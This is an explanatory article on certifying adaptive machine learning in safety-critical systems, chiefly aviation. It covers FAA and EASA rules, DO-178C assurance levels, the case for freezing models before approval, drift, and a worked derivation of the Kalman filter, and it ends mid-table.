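# Assurance and Certification of Adaptive Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems

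## What certification requires and what changes when a system learns in service

Adaptive machine learning systems keep changing after they enter service. They use operational data to update their estimates, parameters or neural network weights, usually to improve performance. Where a failure can kill, this conflicts with the practice of approving an aircraft or a medical device before use, based on the evidence the developer has gathered by then. Once the system has changed, it is hard to determine how far that evidence still applies.

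Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure can cause death, serious injury or major damage. Certification is an authority's formal decision that the system meets the safety rules that apply to it. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021), a review of 217 research papers, stresses that someone other than the developer must state in writing that the product meets its stated requirements. Assurance is the evidence and argument on which the authority bases its decision. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that this evidence give "sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable", which is much less than proof that nothing can go wrong. How much justification is sufficient depends on how bad the failure would be.

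### How much evidence is enough

Aviation has an unusually explicit scale for classifying failures. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure conditions into five classes and sets a maximum frequency for most of them. The circular describes one accepted way of meeting the rules for large aeroplanes.

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
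| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About $10^{-3}$ or less (no calculation required) |
| Major | Much smaller margins, possible injuries | About $10^{-5}$ or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About $10^{-7}$ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About $10^{-9}$ or less |

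People often quote the bottom row as "one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours", and it is easy to misread. The limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately (total loss of pitch control, say), and an aircraft has many of them. The FAA traces the number to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems, which left $10^{-7}$ per hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical. So the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and shared the allowance equally:

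$$10^{-6} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}.$$

The figure of one hundred was chosen for convenience, and the FAA does not treat the result as a goal for the accident rate. A low calculated probability is not enough to comply, because the rule also forbids designs in which a single failure leads to catastrophe. A calculated $10^{-9}$ does not help an applicant if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

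A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to demonstrate the figure by flying one aircraft. Analysts instead calculate it by combining the failure rates of parts that have to fail together. This works for pumps and wiring, whose failure rates can be measured. A programming mistake, however, is present from the first flight and causes harm whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Exhaustive testing finds such mistakes in simple devices, but a complex system has too many internal states to test them all.

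For complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned, documented work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous the work must be. Aviation uses five assurance levels, which match the five classes in the table. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, letters them from A (catastrophic) to E (no safety effect). Tambon and colleagues describe the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 as working on the same principle, with requirements that grow with the risk. The authority accepts the work required at level A as grounds for confidence in a program, although nobody measures that the program fails less than once in a billion hours.

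### The chain, and the item at the end of it

Developers start with what the aircraft must do and derive from that the requirements for each system, then for each item, such as a computer or a program. They design and code the item, then test the item, the system and the aircraft in turn, each against its own requirements. Each piece of code should trace to a requirement that explains why it is there, and each requirement to a test or an analysis. Throughout, configuration control records which version of each requirement, source file, parameter table and test result belong together, so that the authority knows exactly what it approved.

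In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, the computer scientist John Rushby describes the intermediate steps in certifying a flight controller. Engineers design the controller using a mathematical model of the aircraft and verify on that model that the controller is stable, meaning that it brings errors smoothly to zero. They also show that it remains stable when the model is moderately inaccurate. The software must then implement the design exactly, and flight tests validate the whole.

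All of this evidence is about one version of the code with one set of parameter values. The tests bear on the aircraft in service because it carries that same version. In the FAA's circular, the showing that a catastrophe will not occur depends on the manufacturer following the approved design and on operators flying and maintaining the aeroplane by approved procedures. If the manufacturer later modifies the aircraft, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the change affects the safety analysis. Sometimes a single sentence saying that the old analysis still applies is enough, but someone must still write it and it must be correct.

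A certified system can vary if the developer has written down the range of variation beforehand and the evidence covers that range. No two aircraft of a type are exactly alike, and Rushby lists rivets, dents, paint, dirt and weight distribution among the differences that a controller has to tolerate. Many controllers also change their own parameters in flight, because an aircraft that is low, slow and heavy needs different settings from one that is high, fast and light. Engineers call this gain scheduling. Rushby says there are often as many as thirty schedules, and the developer has to certify each one.

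Machine learning weakens the chain even if the model never changes after training, because the training procedure derives rules from data instead of a programmer writing them. The FAA places the break at the step from system requirements to the item, because a neural network may hold thousands of weights and nobody can trace a given weight to a reason for its value. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still recommends developing new standards and certification processes for AI. In a paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), asks for familiar evidence (defined requirements, verification, robustness testing, monitoring, configuration control) and adds controls on the training data.

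That problem concerns how the item was developed. Learning in service creates a separate problem, because the item in operation is no longer the one that was tested. This would be true even if the origin of every weight could be fully traced.

### Three things that can change

"Learning in service" covers changes of very different depth. A system may revise its estimate of a state, such as the aircraft's present altitude, while its model of how aircraft move stays fixed. It may revise a few parameters of a known model, for instance how strongly the aircraft rolls for a given movement of the ailerons. Or it may revise the weights, or even the structure, of a flexible learner, a method such as a neural network that can fit a very wide range of functions. The three look unrelated, yet the arithmetic has a common form:

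$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + K\,(y - \hat y).$$

Here $\theta$ is whatever the system is learning, $y$ is the newest measurement, and $\hat y$ is the system's prediction of $y$ from $\theta_{\text{old}}$. The gain $K$ is the weight the system gives to its prediction error.

For a state, take an aircraft parked on the apron with a noisy altimeter. The sensible estimate after $n$ readings is their average, $m_n$. Since $n\,m_n = (n-1)\,m_{n-1} + y_n$, dividing by $n$ gives

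$$m_n = m_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\,(y_n - m_{n-1}).$$

The prediction is the old average and the gain is $1/n$, so the hundredth reading moves the estimate by a hundredth of the difference between that reading and the prediction. The system can discard each reading after using it, which makes this a recursive estimator. For a moving aircraft, the estimator must also carry the old estimate forward in time before the comparison, and it needs a better choice of gain. The Kalman filter provides both.

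For a parameter, suppose that roll acceleration $y$ is proportional to aileron deflection $u$, so that $y = bu$, and that $b$ drifts with loading or damage. Least squares picks the $b$ that minimises the sum of $(y_i - b u_i)^2$ over all the data so far, which is $b_n = \sum u_i y_i / S_n$ with $S_n = \sum u_i^2$. Splitting off the newest term and rearranging gives

$$b_n = b_{n-1} + \frac{u_n}{S_n}\,(y_n - b_{n-1}u_n).$$

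Suppose earlier manoeuvres left $b = 2.0$ and $S = 9$, and a deflection of 1 now produces an acceleration of 1.5 instead of the predicted 2.0. The gain is $1/10$, so the new estimate is $2.0 - 0.05 = 1.95$. With several parameters, the same calculation uses matrices and is called recursive least squares. Rushby sketches two controller designs, one that adapts using recursive least squares and another that uses a neural network instead.

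For a network, write the prediction as $f(x, w)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ the list of weights. The usual training method takes a small step, of size $\eta$, in the direction that most reduces the squared error $\tfrac12 (y - f)^2$. Differentiating gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\nabla_{\!w} f(x, w_{\text{old}})\,\bigl(y - f(x, w_{\text{old}})\bigr).$$

The gain is now a vector whose entries are the output's sensitivity to each weight, times the step size. Learners that change their structure fit this pattern less well. A Gaussian process predicts from its stored data and adds a point with every measurement. Its predicted curve still moves by a gain times the prediction error, and the gain is larger at inputs it treats as closely related to the one just measured. In a network that grows new neurons, the weights follow the rule, but the formula does not cover the decision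 to add a neuron.

Whether adaptation is acceptable therefore depends on what is being updated and how the gain is determined, not on the form of the update. A second instrument can check an altitude. The parameter $b$ has a physical meaning, so an engineer can say in advance that a value of 50, or a negative one, must be wrong. A single weight in a large network usually means nothing by itself, so nobody can specify its safe range. In the altimeter example, engineers can compute every gain before the first reading arrives, and in the roll example the gain depends only on the deflections. In the network, the gain depends on the current weights, and therefore on everything the network has encountered so far, and a correction made for one input can change the output for largely unrelated inputs.

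Official definitions depend more on what changes than on how it changes. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA defines online learning as learning in which data from operation continuously update the model's parameters. This definition excludes a navigation filter that revises a position. EASA also separates online learning from the "adaptivity" of a system that alters its feedback to cope with failures or a changing environment. The roll parameter could arguably be classed as either.

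### Who checks the new values, and when

The phrase "systems that keep learning" often leaves unclear whether the model changes through updates or during operation. A manufacturer can collect data from the fleet, retrain the model on the ground and send out an update. Each aircraft flies with a frozen model, whose parameters do not change after approval, until the next version replaces it. The FAA calls this "learned" AI and expects each new version to go through safety assurance, which limits how often updates can come. In online learning, the system changes its own parameters during operation, and a new value may take effect within a fraction of a second. The FAA calls this "learning" AI and concludes that assurance has to address the learning itself, because nobody can qualify each version. Online learning also soon leaves a fleet of a hundred aircraft with a hundred different models,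 whereas retraining on the ground gives them all the same one.

In those hundred aircraft, the response to a given input now depends on a history that nobody has seen yet. Rushby objects that an adaptive controller is not a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm, as the software guidelines expect. Taken literally, that seems too strong, because the update rule is itself a fixed algorithm, and the same program given the same history of measurements will normally produce the same outputs. Ordinary certified software also has memory. Many autopilots, for example, add up past errors to cancel a steady one. The dependence on unseen history hardly matters for the altimeter, because an average of readings between 900 and 1,100 feet stays within that range whatever order they come in. Nobody can find such a bound for a large network by inspection, so somebody has to prove one, enforce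 one from outside or operate without one.

Engineers and regulators have given four answers. The first is to freeze the model before approval, so that the model in service is the one the developer tested. The second is to let a system adapt in service only if its developer has proved in advance how it will behave under every adaptation it can make. The third is to leave the learner unproved and add a verified guard that can override it before it does harm. The fourth is for the authority to approve a procedure for change, including which changes the developer may make and how to check each one, instead of approving each new version.

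## The case for freezing the model before approval

Aviation regulators have adopted the first answer. In the second issue of its concept paper, published in March 2024, EASA confines its guidance to models trained offline and "frozen" at the time of approval, and leaves online learning out. The concept paper is not law. EASA wrote it to show applicants what the agency will probably expect of them. It already shapes real projects, however. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that EASA has used the paper's objectives to set conditions for the first applications. (The three work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they write as applicants.)

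The restriction is partly caution about a new technology, but there is also a technical argument for it. Most of the evidence anyone knows how to gather about a learned model applies to one particular version of it.

### What a fixed model makes possible

Nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, so EASA instead asks for what it calls learning assurance. The applicant must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model generalises, meaning that it performs well enough on unseen data. Objective LM-04 calls for quantified bounds on how much worse the model may perform in service than in testing.

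The simplest such bound shows why freezing matters. Suppose a model has an unknown failure rate $p$ and fails on a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ test cases. If the developer fixed the model before drawing the cases, and drew them independently from the conditions the model will meet in service, then a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, $n$ comes to about 15,000 cases. That is a manageable test campaign, and the size of the network does not enter into it.

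If the model keeps learning, it may end up in any of $K$ states. For the bound to cover all of them, $\ln(1/\delta)$ has to become $\ln(K/\delta)$. A small network of 1,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has $2^{32000}$ possible states, so the same margin requires about 111 million cases. Even then, the developer would have to rerun the tests on whichever state the network had reached, because each state has its own $\hat p$. This calculation is crude, since a real learner visits a tiny fraction of those states, and sharper methods require fewer cases. But any sharper method needs a proof about which states the learner can reach, which a frozen model does not need.

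Freezing the model also keeps training on the ground. EASA's approach separates training from inference, the running of the trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that an applicant has to qualify its training tools only if it wants to claim credit for them. Otherwise, it can treat training as an untrusted way to produce a candidate model and focus on checking that model. An engineer can train ten networks, reject nine and ship the tenth. A system that learns in flight has no such selection step because it uses every intermediate result immediately. Its training code also becomes airborne software that needs its own evidence.

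The FAA has told manufacturers that it wants measurements of how closely the deployed model's outputs match the expected ones, how large its error is likely to be, and how sharply its output moves when an input changes slightly. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency worries that the standard now in preparation puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. Such measurements are of little use if the model is different a week later, so the FAA's approach arguably depends on freezing even more than EASA's does.

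### Where adaptation strains the software standard

The most direct study of the conflict between adaptation and the existing rules is *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (2016), which the FAA commissioned from NASA and Honeywell. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues start from the premise behind all safety assurance in aviation, that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. They define an adaptive system as one that changes its behaviour through active feedback when the system or its surroundings change. They note that industrial plants and missiles already used such systems, but civil aviation did not.

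The Honeywell team assessed one example of an adaptive controller against each objective of DO-178C. It found it extremely difficult to determine whether adaptive systems in general can meet the objectives, but possible to do so for a specific system. This finding does not rule out compliance, so it leaves room for the second of the four answers. The team also proposed additional system-level objectives, because some of what has to be shown about an adaptive system lies outside the software.

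DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A software, 69 for level B, 62 for level C and 26 for level D. The table below shows how the main groups of objectives apply to a frozen neural network and to one that learns in flight.

| What DO-178C asks | Frozen network | Network that learns in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements are accurate and verifiable | Strained, since training data stand in for some of the requirements | Requirements must also hold for weights that nobody has seen |
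| Code traces to requirements | The code does, the weights do not | The update rule traces too, but not the values it produces |
| The program meets its requirements on normal inputs | Testable, since the same input gives the same output | A result holds for the weights at the time of the test |
| The program withstands abnormal inputs | A bad reading does harm while it lasts | A bad reading can persist in the weights |
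| Tests exercise the structure of the code | Easy to meet, and says little | The same |
| Parameter files are correct and verified | Done once, before release | The system rewrites the file |
| The program fits the processor's time and memory | Measurable | Measurable unless the network grows |

Freezing the model makes a real difference only in the rows on normal inputs, abnormal inputs and parameter files. Any model that learns from data, frozen or not, has problems with traceability and with coverage, the check that tests have exercised every part of the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100% coverage.

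The row on abnormal inputs is the easiest to underrate, and it applies to much simpler learners than networks. Take the roll parameter from the previous section, where the estimate stood at $b = 1.95$ with $S = 10$. Suppose a faulty sensor now reports a roll acceleration of 12 for a deflection of 1. The sum $S$ rises to 11, and the new estimate is

$$1.95 + \frac{12 - 1.95}{11} \approx 2.86.$$

One bad reading has made the controller overestimate the ailerons' effect by almost half. Even if every later reading is perfect, again with a deflection of 1, the estimate takes 190 readings to return to within 0.05 of the right value. If $b$ had been frozen at 1.95, the bad reading would not have changed it. A competent designer would add a rule to reject implausible readings, but that rule needs evidence too, because one that rejects too much will also reject the first signs of real damage to the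 wing.

The FAA warns that a learning system may pick up anomalous or inaccurate information and so weaken its original safety profile. For "learned" AI, which is static in operation, the agency expects existing regulations on aircraft systems to be adequate, although the methods for showing compliance need work. For "learning" AI, developers would have to make assurance part of the learning process or build it into the operating environment. The agency regards this as a research topic and suggests that it may require new regulations, such as rules for active monitoring or recurrent certification. On its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, the agency says that safety assurance for systems that keep improving over their operating life "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

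### How far a frozen model can go

EASA's guidance requires a model to be frozen before approval, but freezing is not sufficient for the most critical functions. The 2024 concept paper sets limits by assurance level. Aircraft items use levels A to D, described in the previous section. Ground-based air traffic software uses two numbered scales, SWAL and AL, on which 1 is the most demanding.

| | Aircraft items | SWAL | AL |
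|---|---|---|---|
| EASA (2024), supervised learning | Not A or B | Not 1 or 2 | Not 1, 2 or 3 |
| EASA (2024), unsupervised learning | D only | 4 only | 5 only |
| Draft ED-324 (2025), supervised learning | Up to C | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |

Unsupervised learning uses training data without the right answers attached, and EASA considers the methods for bounding its generalisation less mature than those for supervised learning. Engineers can sometimes give a component a lower assurance level than the function it serves, because another component backs it up. EASA allows no such reduction for items inside the part of the system that contains the model, so engineers cannot use it to get around the limits. EASA says it set the limits because there is little operating experience and because nobody yet has an accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.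 It promises to revisit the limits as experience grows.

The number of tests required suggests why the top levels are so hard to meet. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. Showing a rate below $10^{-5}$ per decision takes 300,000 tests without a failure, and showing $10^{-9}$ takes three billion, all of them representative of service. Freezing the model makes this kind of argument valid but does not reduce the number of tests required.

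The last row of the table comes from a draft standard that is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, is writing it, and it will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the seventh draft. That draft covers only "non-adaptive" models trained offline by supervised learning, and the committee lists preventing online learning as one of the ways it limits risk. The draft treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which leaves no category for a model that is still improving.

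The draft standard and EASA's concept paper both stop at level C for aircraft, but for ground equipment the draft extends to SWAL 2 and AL 3, both of which EASA excludes. Unless one of the documents changes, a supplier of air traffic equipment could follow the standard and still fall outside EASA's 2024 limits.

ED-324 remains unpublished in early December 2026. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The delay matters to EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support its own rules.

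In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as aviation's response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow later. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary for drone operators, lists online learning among the exclusions, together with systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If that summary is accurate, freezing the model is moving from guidance into regulation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that consultation closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework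 to each branch of aviation.

EASA released the third issue of its concept paper as a proposal on 3 June 2026. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a human may supervise remotely or not at all. None of these is the same as learning in service. In reinforcement learning, a program practises in some environment and adjusts its parameters in response to rewards and penalties. It can do this entirely in a simulator, and the developer can then freeze the result like any other model. EASA's 2024 paper listed reinforcement learning and online learning as separate exclusions, and in the June announcement EASA lifts the first but does not mention the second. The level of automation also doesn't depend on whether a model learns in service, since a frozen model can have full authority over an aircraft and a learning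 one can merely give advice.

The proposed issue does loosen one limit in the 2024 paper, which ruled out assurance level reductions for items in the learned part of a system. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog post on the proposed issue's opening chapters, describes a "net safety benefit" rule under which a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where failure would be catastrophic.

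The FAA has no equivalent table of limits and works case by case. In its first, modest example, Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally heavy algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes with a compact neural network. The function is level D, the lowest level that carries any software objectives, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins submitted the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as proof that existing processes can accommodate machine learning, but it shows this only for a fixed network at level D. They add that the FAA's first approvals will go to static models, and that the network was not excused from any of the usual assurance requirements.

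Standards outside aviation vary more. IEC 61508, the parent standard for functional safety in industry, comes closest to a ban. Its 2010 edition marks "dynamic reconfiguration" of software and the use of AI to correct faults as not recommended at the three higher of its four integrity levels, though developers may still use either technique if they justify it. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technology into three classes by whether existing safety standards can handle it. The first class can follow those standards as they are, the second needs compensating measures, and nobody has yet identified sufficient measures for the third. The report combines these classes with a scale for how directly the AI affects safety. Under ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers road vehicles, an AI system needs a safety argument, and safety work continues after sale, when the manufacturer monitors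 vehicles in the field. Both newer documents organise the evidence around risk, whereas the aviation texts begin by excluding a class of systems.

### What happens to a frozen model over time

The main objection to freezing is that a frozen model can become wrong as service conditions change. Sensors age, airlines open new routes, and maintenance practices change. The bound given earlier also requires test cases drawn from the conditions the model will meet in service, so it may no longer hold after such changes.

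The best measurements of how frozen models perform over time come from other fields. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models that predict whether a hospital patient will develop a kidney injury. They trained the models on admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, froze them, and tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years. The models kept their ability to rank patients by risk, but their predicted risks became too high, largely because the injury had become less common. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

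In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and tracked the error as the time since training increased. Quality declined in 91% of the cases. Some models performed well for a long time and then deteriorated abruptly.

Neither study shows how fast an airborne model would degrade. Hospitals and markets change in ways that aerodynamics does not, and airlines inspect and recalibrate sensors on a schedule. The 91% figure also includes any decline, however small, and a small loss of accuracy may not affect safety. Still, the studies show that a model can get worse after passing its tests.

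Regulators' first answer to changing conditions is that the developer should anticipate them. The FAA requires the developer of a learned system to consider operating conditions over the product's whole life, and EASA wants a formal definition of the conditions for which the model is designed. Sensor ageing, for example, is foreseeable, so a developer can train and test the model on data from both old and new sensors, and the frozen model then covers both. This works for changes that someone anticipated, but it reduces performance somewhat, because a model that must tolerate every sensor condition cannot be tuned to the current one.

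Unanticipated changes have to be noticed, and EASA now suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect performance degradation and data drift after deployment. In the kidney study, a hospital that monitored only how well the model ranked patients by risk would have seen nine years of steady performance and missed the error in the predicted risks. Detecting it required comparing those predictions with patients' outcomes. In aviation, the correct answer often becomes known late or never. Most flights will land safely even if a model underestimates the risk of a runway incursion, so safe landings may not reveal the error.

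Once someone has noticed the problem, the manufacturer can retrain the model on recent data and release a new version. Defenders of freezing say that this is all the adaptation most systems need. Whether they are right depends on a race between the drift and the paperwork. Let $e_0$ be the error of a freshly trained model, $r$ the rate at which drift adds to it, $L$ the time from collecting the data to releasing the update, and $T$ the time between releases. Just before a replacement arrives, the model in service rests on data of age $L + T$. Keeping its error within a tolerance $e_{\max}$ therefore requires

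$$T \le \frac{e_{\max} - e_0}{r} - L.$$

Suppose the tolerance is 5%, a new model starts at 2%, and drift adds a quarter of a percentage point per month. The data may then be at most twelve months old. If retraining and approval take eight months, the manufacturer has to release an update every four months. If the drift is twice as fast, the limit falls to six months and no schedule works, because each update is out of date before its release. The formula assumes steady drift, so the abrupt failures that Vela and colleagues observed would make the problem worse.

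Because of this constraint, the FAA wants the effort of assuring an update to be proportionate to the revision. Medical-device regulators approve plans for changes in advance, which is also meant to shorten $L$.

For slow drift that affects a whole fleet, periodic updates look like a good answer, and the case for learning in service is weak. Updates work less well when each aircraft drifts differently, because an update trained on the fleet's pooled data fits the average aircraft. A manufacturer could supply separate parameters for each aircraft, but it would then have to verify every set. Periodic updates cannot help when the change happens within a single flight. If an aircraft loses part of a control surface, the control system has seconds to estimate how the aircraft now responds. Any quantity that has to be estimated while it is changing poses the same problem, though less dramatically.

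## The Kalman filter as a precedent for certified adaptation

An airliner in cruise covers more than 200 metres every second, and every measurement of its position contains some error. Its navigation system therefore has to keep revising its position estimate, using data that did not exist when the authority approved the design. Authorities have accepted this for decades. The usual algorithm is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960 and NASA soon put into the Apollo navigation computer.

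This is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants adaptive systems certified. It belongs to the second of the four answers, because engineers work out how the error will behave before the first flight, and nobody approves each new estimate. If that is enough for a position estimate, it might also be enough for a roll parameter, and perhaps even for the weights of a network. How widely the precedent applies depends on what makes the advance analysis possible, which is easiest to see in the derivation.

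### The filter for one variable

Take a single quantity $x$, such as an altitude, with one measurement $y$ at each time step:

$$x_k = a\,x_{k-1} + w_k, \qquad y_k = x_k + v_k.$$

The coefficient $a$ describes how $x$ evolves without disturbances. The process noise $w_k$ represents disturbances such as gusts, and $v_k$ is the measurement error. Both have mean zero, with variances $q$ and $r$ respectively, and no noise value is correlated with any other. The filter stores only its estimate $\hat x$ and the variance $P$ of the estimate's error.

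Each step starts with a prediction, which carries the old estimate forward before the new measurement comes in:

$$\hat x_k^- = a\,\hat x_{k-1}, \qquad P_k^- = a^2 P_{k-1} + q.$$

The superscript minus marks a predicted value. The prediction step multiplies the old error by $a$, which multiplies its variance by $a^2$, and the process noise adds $q$ to that variance.

The filter then forms the innovation, the difference between the measurement and the prediction:

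$$\nu_k = y_k - \hat x_k^-, \qquad S_k = P_k^- + r.$$

Part of the innovation comes from error in the prediction and part from error in the instrument. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to $S_k$.

Next comes the gain. Suppose the filter corrects its prediction by $K$ times the innovation. The error that remains is $(1-K)$ times the prediction error minus $K$ times the measurement error, and its variance is

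$$(1-K)^2 P_k^- + K^2 r.$$

A large $K$ lets in a lot of measurement noise, and a small one leaves most of the prediction error in place. Setting the derivative with respect to $K$ to zero gives the best compromise:

$$K_k = \frac{P_k^-}{P_k^- + r}.$$

The gain is the prediction's share of the total variance. If the prediction and the instrument are equally uncertain, the filter averages the predicted and measured values.

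The step ends with the correction and the new variance:

$$\hat x_k = \hat x_k^- + K_k \nu_k, \qquad P_k = (1-K_k)\,P_k^-.$$

Averaging altimeter readings on a parked aircraft is the special case with $a = 1$, $q = 0$ and no initial information. The formula then gives a gain of $1/n$. On a moving aircraft, process noise keeps the filter's gain from shrinking to zero.

### Several variables at once

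A real navigation filter estimates position, velocity and usually several sensor errors together. The state $x$ becomes a list of numbers, and matrices replace the constants: $F$ for how the state evolves, $H$ for how the measurements depend on it, and $Q$ and $R$ for the covariances of the two noises. Lall, in *The Kalman filter*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, calls the two halves of the calculation the time update and the measurement update:

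$$\hat x_k^- = F\hat x_{k-1}, \qquad P_k^- = F P_{k-1} F^T + Q$$

$$\nu_k = y_k - H\hat x_k^-, \qquad S_k = H P_k^- H^T + R, \qquad K_k = P_k^- H^T S_k^{-1}$$

$$\hat x_k = \hat x_k^- + K_k\nu_k, \qquad P_k = (I - K_k H)\,P_k^-$$

The main thing the matrices add is that the filter can estimate quantities that no instrument measures. Let the state be altitude and climb rate, with an altimeter as the only sensor, so that $H = (1 \;\; 0)$. Suppose that the predicted covariance is

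$$P^- = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and that $R = 2$. Then $S = 4$ and the gain is $(0.5,\; 0.25)$. If the altimeter reads 4 metres above the prediction, the filter raises its altitude by 2 metres and its climb rate by 1 metre per second. The second correction comes from the off-diagonal 1, which records that an aircraft higher than predicted has probably been climbing faster than predicted.

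### What engineers can prove before the first flight

The formulas for $P$ and $K$ contain no measurements. They use only $F$, $H$, $Q$, $R$ and the starting covariance, all of which the designer chooses. As Lall points out, engineers can therefore calculate the error covariance before making any observation. They can also print the complete list of gains and review it like any other table of parameters. (A satellite dropping out of view changes $H$ and so changes the gain, but the designer can calculate the gains for that case too.)

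The equation for the error $e_k = x_k - \hat x_k$ is just as convenient:

$$e_k = (I - K_kH)(F e_{k-1} + w_k) - K_k v_k.$$

Neither the estimate nor the measurement appears on the right-hand side of the equation, so the error behaves the same way at 300 feet as at 30,000, and on an aircraft's first flight as on its thousandth. One analysis therefore covers every value the estimate can take.

Several guarantees follow, and they do not all need the same assumptions.

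| Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The error averages zero | $F$ and $H$ are right, both noises average zero, and so does the error in the starting estimate |
| No linear estimator has a smaller mean squared error | As above, and the noise values are uncorrelated, with the covariances that the designer assumed |
| No estimator of any kind has a smaller mean squared error | As above, and the starting state and the noises are Gaussian |
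| The covariance settles at one value, and old errors die away | $F$, $H$, $Q$ and $R$ are constant, no measurement is perfect, and the system is detectable and stabilisable |
| Every step takes the same amount of computation | The numbers of states and measurements are fixed |

The first guarantee requires few assumptions. If the errors average zero at one step, the error equation makes them average zero at the next, for any sequence of gains fixed in advance. Optimality requires more, because a nonlinear method might do better if the noise is not Gaussian. The University of Washington's *Stochastic State Estimation (Kalman Filter)* states that more advanced nonlinear estimation will not improve the result when the noise is Gaussian.

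The fourth row probably matters most for certification, because it describes what happens on a long flight after a bad start. Detectability means that any part of the state that the measurements cannot reveal dies away by itself. If an altimeter had an unknown constant bias that no other instrument could expose, the system would not be detectable, and filtering could not remove the error. Stabilisability means that process noise reaches every part of the state that does not die away by itself. The average of altimeter readings fails this condition because $q = 0$ and a constant altitude never dies away, so its gain falls towards zero.

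In *The Steady-State Filter*, Shimkin (2016) proves the result in a way that shows what each condition does. If the system is detectable, some filter with a constant gain has a bounded error covariance. The Kalman filter is optimal, so its covariance cannot be larger. A larger starting covariance never leads to a smaller one later, so a covariance that starts at zero never decreases. Because it is also bounded, it converges. If the system is also stabilisable, old errors die away under the limiting gain. For any other starting covariance, the sequence lies between the one that starts at zero and the one for a filter that uses the limiting gain throughout, and both of those converge to the same limit.

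The theorem does not require the system to be stable. In one of Lall's examples, which has six state variables, the motions never die out and the signal becomes increasingly variable, but the variance of the error in predicting the next measurement still settles at 18.7.

The last row of the table covers a mundane requirement of the software standard. Lall notes that the direct formula for the same estimate inverts a matrix that grows with every measurement, which would eventually overload any flight computer. The recursive version uses matrices of fixed size, so engineers can measure its worst-case running time once.

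### A random walk, worked through

Suppose a quantity drifts at random, with $a = 1$, process variance $q = 1$ and measurement variance $r = 2$, in metres squared. Once the predicted variance has stopped changing, one full step must leave it where it was:

$$P^- = \frac{r\,P^-}{P^- + r} + q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (P^-)^2 - P^- - 2 = 0.$$

The positive solution is $P^- = 2$. The gain is then $2/(2+2) = 0.5$, and the corrected variance is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. Each prediction raises the variance from 1 to 2, and each measurement brings it back to 1.

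The next table follows the calculation from two bad guesses about the starting variance. An engineer can fill it in without a single measurement.

| Step | Predicted variance, starting at 10 | Gain | Predicted variance, starting at 0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 0.833 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.571 | 1.00 | 0.333 |
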